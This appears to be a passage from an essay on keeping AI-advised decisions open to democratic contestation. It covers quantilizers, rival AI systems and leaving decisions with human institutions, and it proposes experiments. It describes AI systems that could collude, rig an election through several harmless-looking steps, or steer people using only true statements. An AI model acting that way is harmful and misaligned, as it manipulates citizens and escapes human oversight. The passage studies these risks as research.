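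Carey also tested the method on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forward earned points for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimizer leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than optimizers by the true measure in all three games. Only the quantilizer that used the top 1% clearly beat imitation, and only in the hopping game. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in the only game where the theory's guarantee applied.

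Quantilization also protects less well when an AI makes repeated choices. Suppose rigging an election takes three steps, and the official would take each one by chance once in 100 times. The official would then take all three once in a million times. An AI that quantilizes each step separately, at 10%, could make each step ten times as likely and the whole scheme a thousand times as likely. This matters more for contestation than for a single purchase of shares, because lock-in may well happen through many small steps.

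In a discussion of risk-averse AI on Forethought's newsletter, one reply called training a quantilizer an open problem. A company that did train one would compete against companies whose systems optimize harder. If the base distribution comes from the actions of officials who routinely ignore some parents, the quantilizer will ignore those parents too.

### Several systems under different control

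Another safeguard is to avoid having one dominant optimizer. If different towns, parties and companies control different AI systems, no single mistaken score decides everything, and people who distrust one adviser can consult another. Polycentric governance relies partly on this division of control. Przeworski offers some historical support, reporting that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature. This is a correlation, though, and it may be that one party comes to dominate in democracies that are already weak.

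Rivalry doesn't guarantee contestation, however, because rivals can manufacture either consensus or division among citizens. Kunievsky's model also covers two elites that alternate in power and always want opposite policies. Suppose getting its policy is worth 1 to an elite, and shifting opinion by a share x costs 10x². A rival will then pay to shift opinion by at most about 32 points, so whoever rules first can protect a policy for the next term by raising support to 82%. If the cost falls to 4x², only unanimous support protects the policy. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, cheap persuasion leads both sides to keep the public evenly divided, since neither can lock the other out.

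Powerful systems might also fight, and people would suffer most of the damage. Or the systems might make a deal with each other. Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently intelligent agents could act together as a single agent, and people would then face one optimizer again.

A change in who controls force could make rivals less willing to follow the rules. Przeworski argues that voting keeps the peace partly because it shows who would probably win a fight. This works while people are about equally strong, but he notes that it stops working once warfare becomes professional and technical. If machines did most of the fighting, a party with 60% of the votes could no longer count on being the stronger side.

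### Decisions that stay with human institutions

The remaining approach leaves contestation out of the AI's objective. Councils, courts and elections make the decisions, and the AI supplies information without trying to bring about any particular result. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski distinguishes democracy as a method for processing whatever conflicts arise from democracy as the embodiment of values that people want it to realize. An AI with contestation as its goal would treat democracy as a value to maximize. Leaving contestation out of the objective keeps democracy as a method, which people can use to argue about the AI, among other things.

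Przeworski's account of why rivals accept elections helps explain the appeal. In theory, they could sign a contract that gave a dictator fixed powers and everyone else a fixed share. But no contract can cover every situation, and whoever controls the matters it omits can use them to weaken the others until the contract is worthless. So the rivals write down what they can and let control over the rest alternate. An AI's objective is also an incomplete contract, and if the AI or a single company interprets the gaps, it takes the dictator's position. Letting elected bodies change the limits, with none of them holding that power permanently, answers the question of who sets the limits better than the other proposals do.

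Making contestation a goal is still an incomplete answer. A majority in office could write rules for the AI that keep that majority in power. Institutions are slow, and voters may reject a policy that would have saved lives. A council that waits for debate may lose out to one that lets its AI decide. A deadlocked legislature can leave an urgent problem unsolved even while everyone keeps the right to object.

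It is also hard for an AI to inform people without steering them. An AI that answers a parent's question about selection has to pick a few facts out of thousands. If it can predict how the parent will react to each one, it can steer using only true statements, so forbidding lies doesn't prevent this. Removing any reward that depends on the town's decision would help more, though a company that sells the AI may have its own preferences.

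### Experiments that would separate these proposals

Researchers could test many of these claims on a small scale. Suppose groups of 100 people make a series of decisions about real money, each with an AI adviser. Some advisers are rewarded for even splits, uncertain results or responsiveness. Others pursue welfare under rules about outcomes or actions, and the rest are quantilizers. The researchers would vary optimization strength by having each adviser choose the best of 1, 16, 256 or 4,096 possible messages, which is 0, 4, 8 or 12 bits.

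Researchers could measure contestation without using any adviser's own score by giving a few randomly chosen members of some groups sound new evidence against the leading option, and giving members of other groups a worthless argument. In healthy groups, the evidence should change the decision much more often than the worthless argument does. If stronger optimization shrinks that difference when the adviser has responsiveness as a goal, but not when it follows rules about its actions, then rules are the better choice. If the difference shrinks in both cases, the argument for weaker optimization or for keeping AI out of decisions becomes stronger.

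A second experiment would test the difference between informing a group and steering it. Two advisers would be allowed to make only true statements. One would earn reward when the group picked an option that the researchers had secretly assigned, and the other when members answered factual questions correctly. If groups with the first adviser drifted toward the assigned option, a ban on lying would be too weak to prevent steering.

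Giving each group two advisers, assigned to opposite options, would test the case for using several systems. Kunievsky's model predicts that opinion will settle near an even split when messages take very few resources to produce, and that one side may try to make opinion hard to change when they take more. If sound evidence instead changed more decisions with two advisers than with one, that would support using competing systems. For quantilizers, the most useful test is a long simulated task in which serious harm requires several steps that each look harmless.

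Poor results would be more informative than good ones. If Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can predict the breaking point, an adviser that behaves well at 12 bits could still fail at 30.
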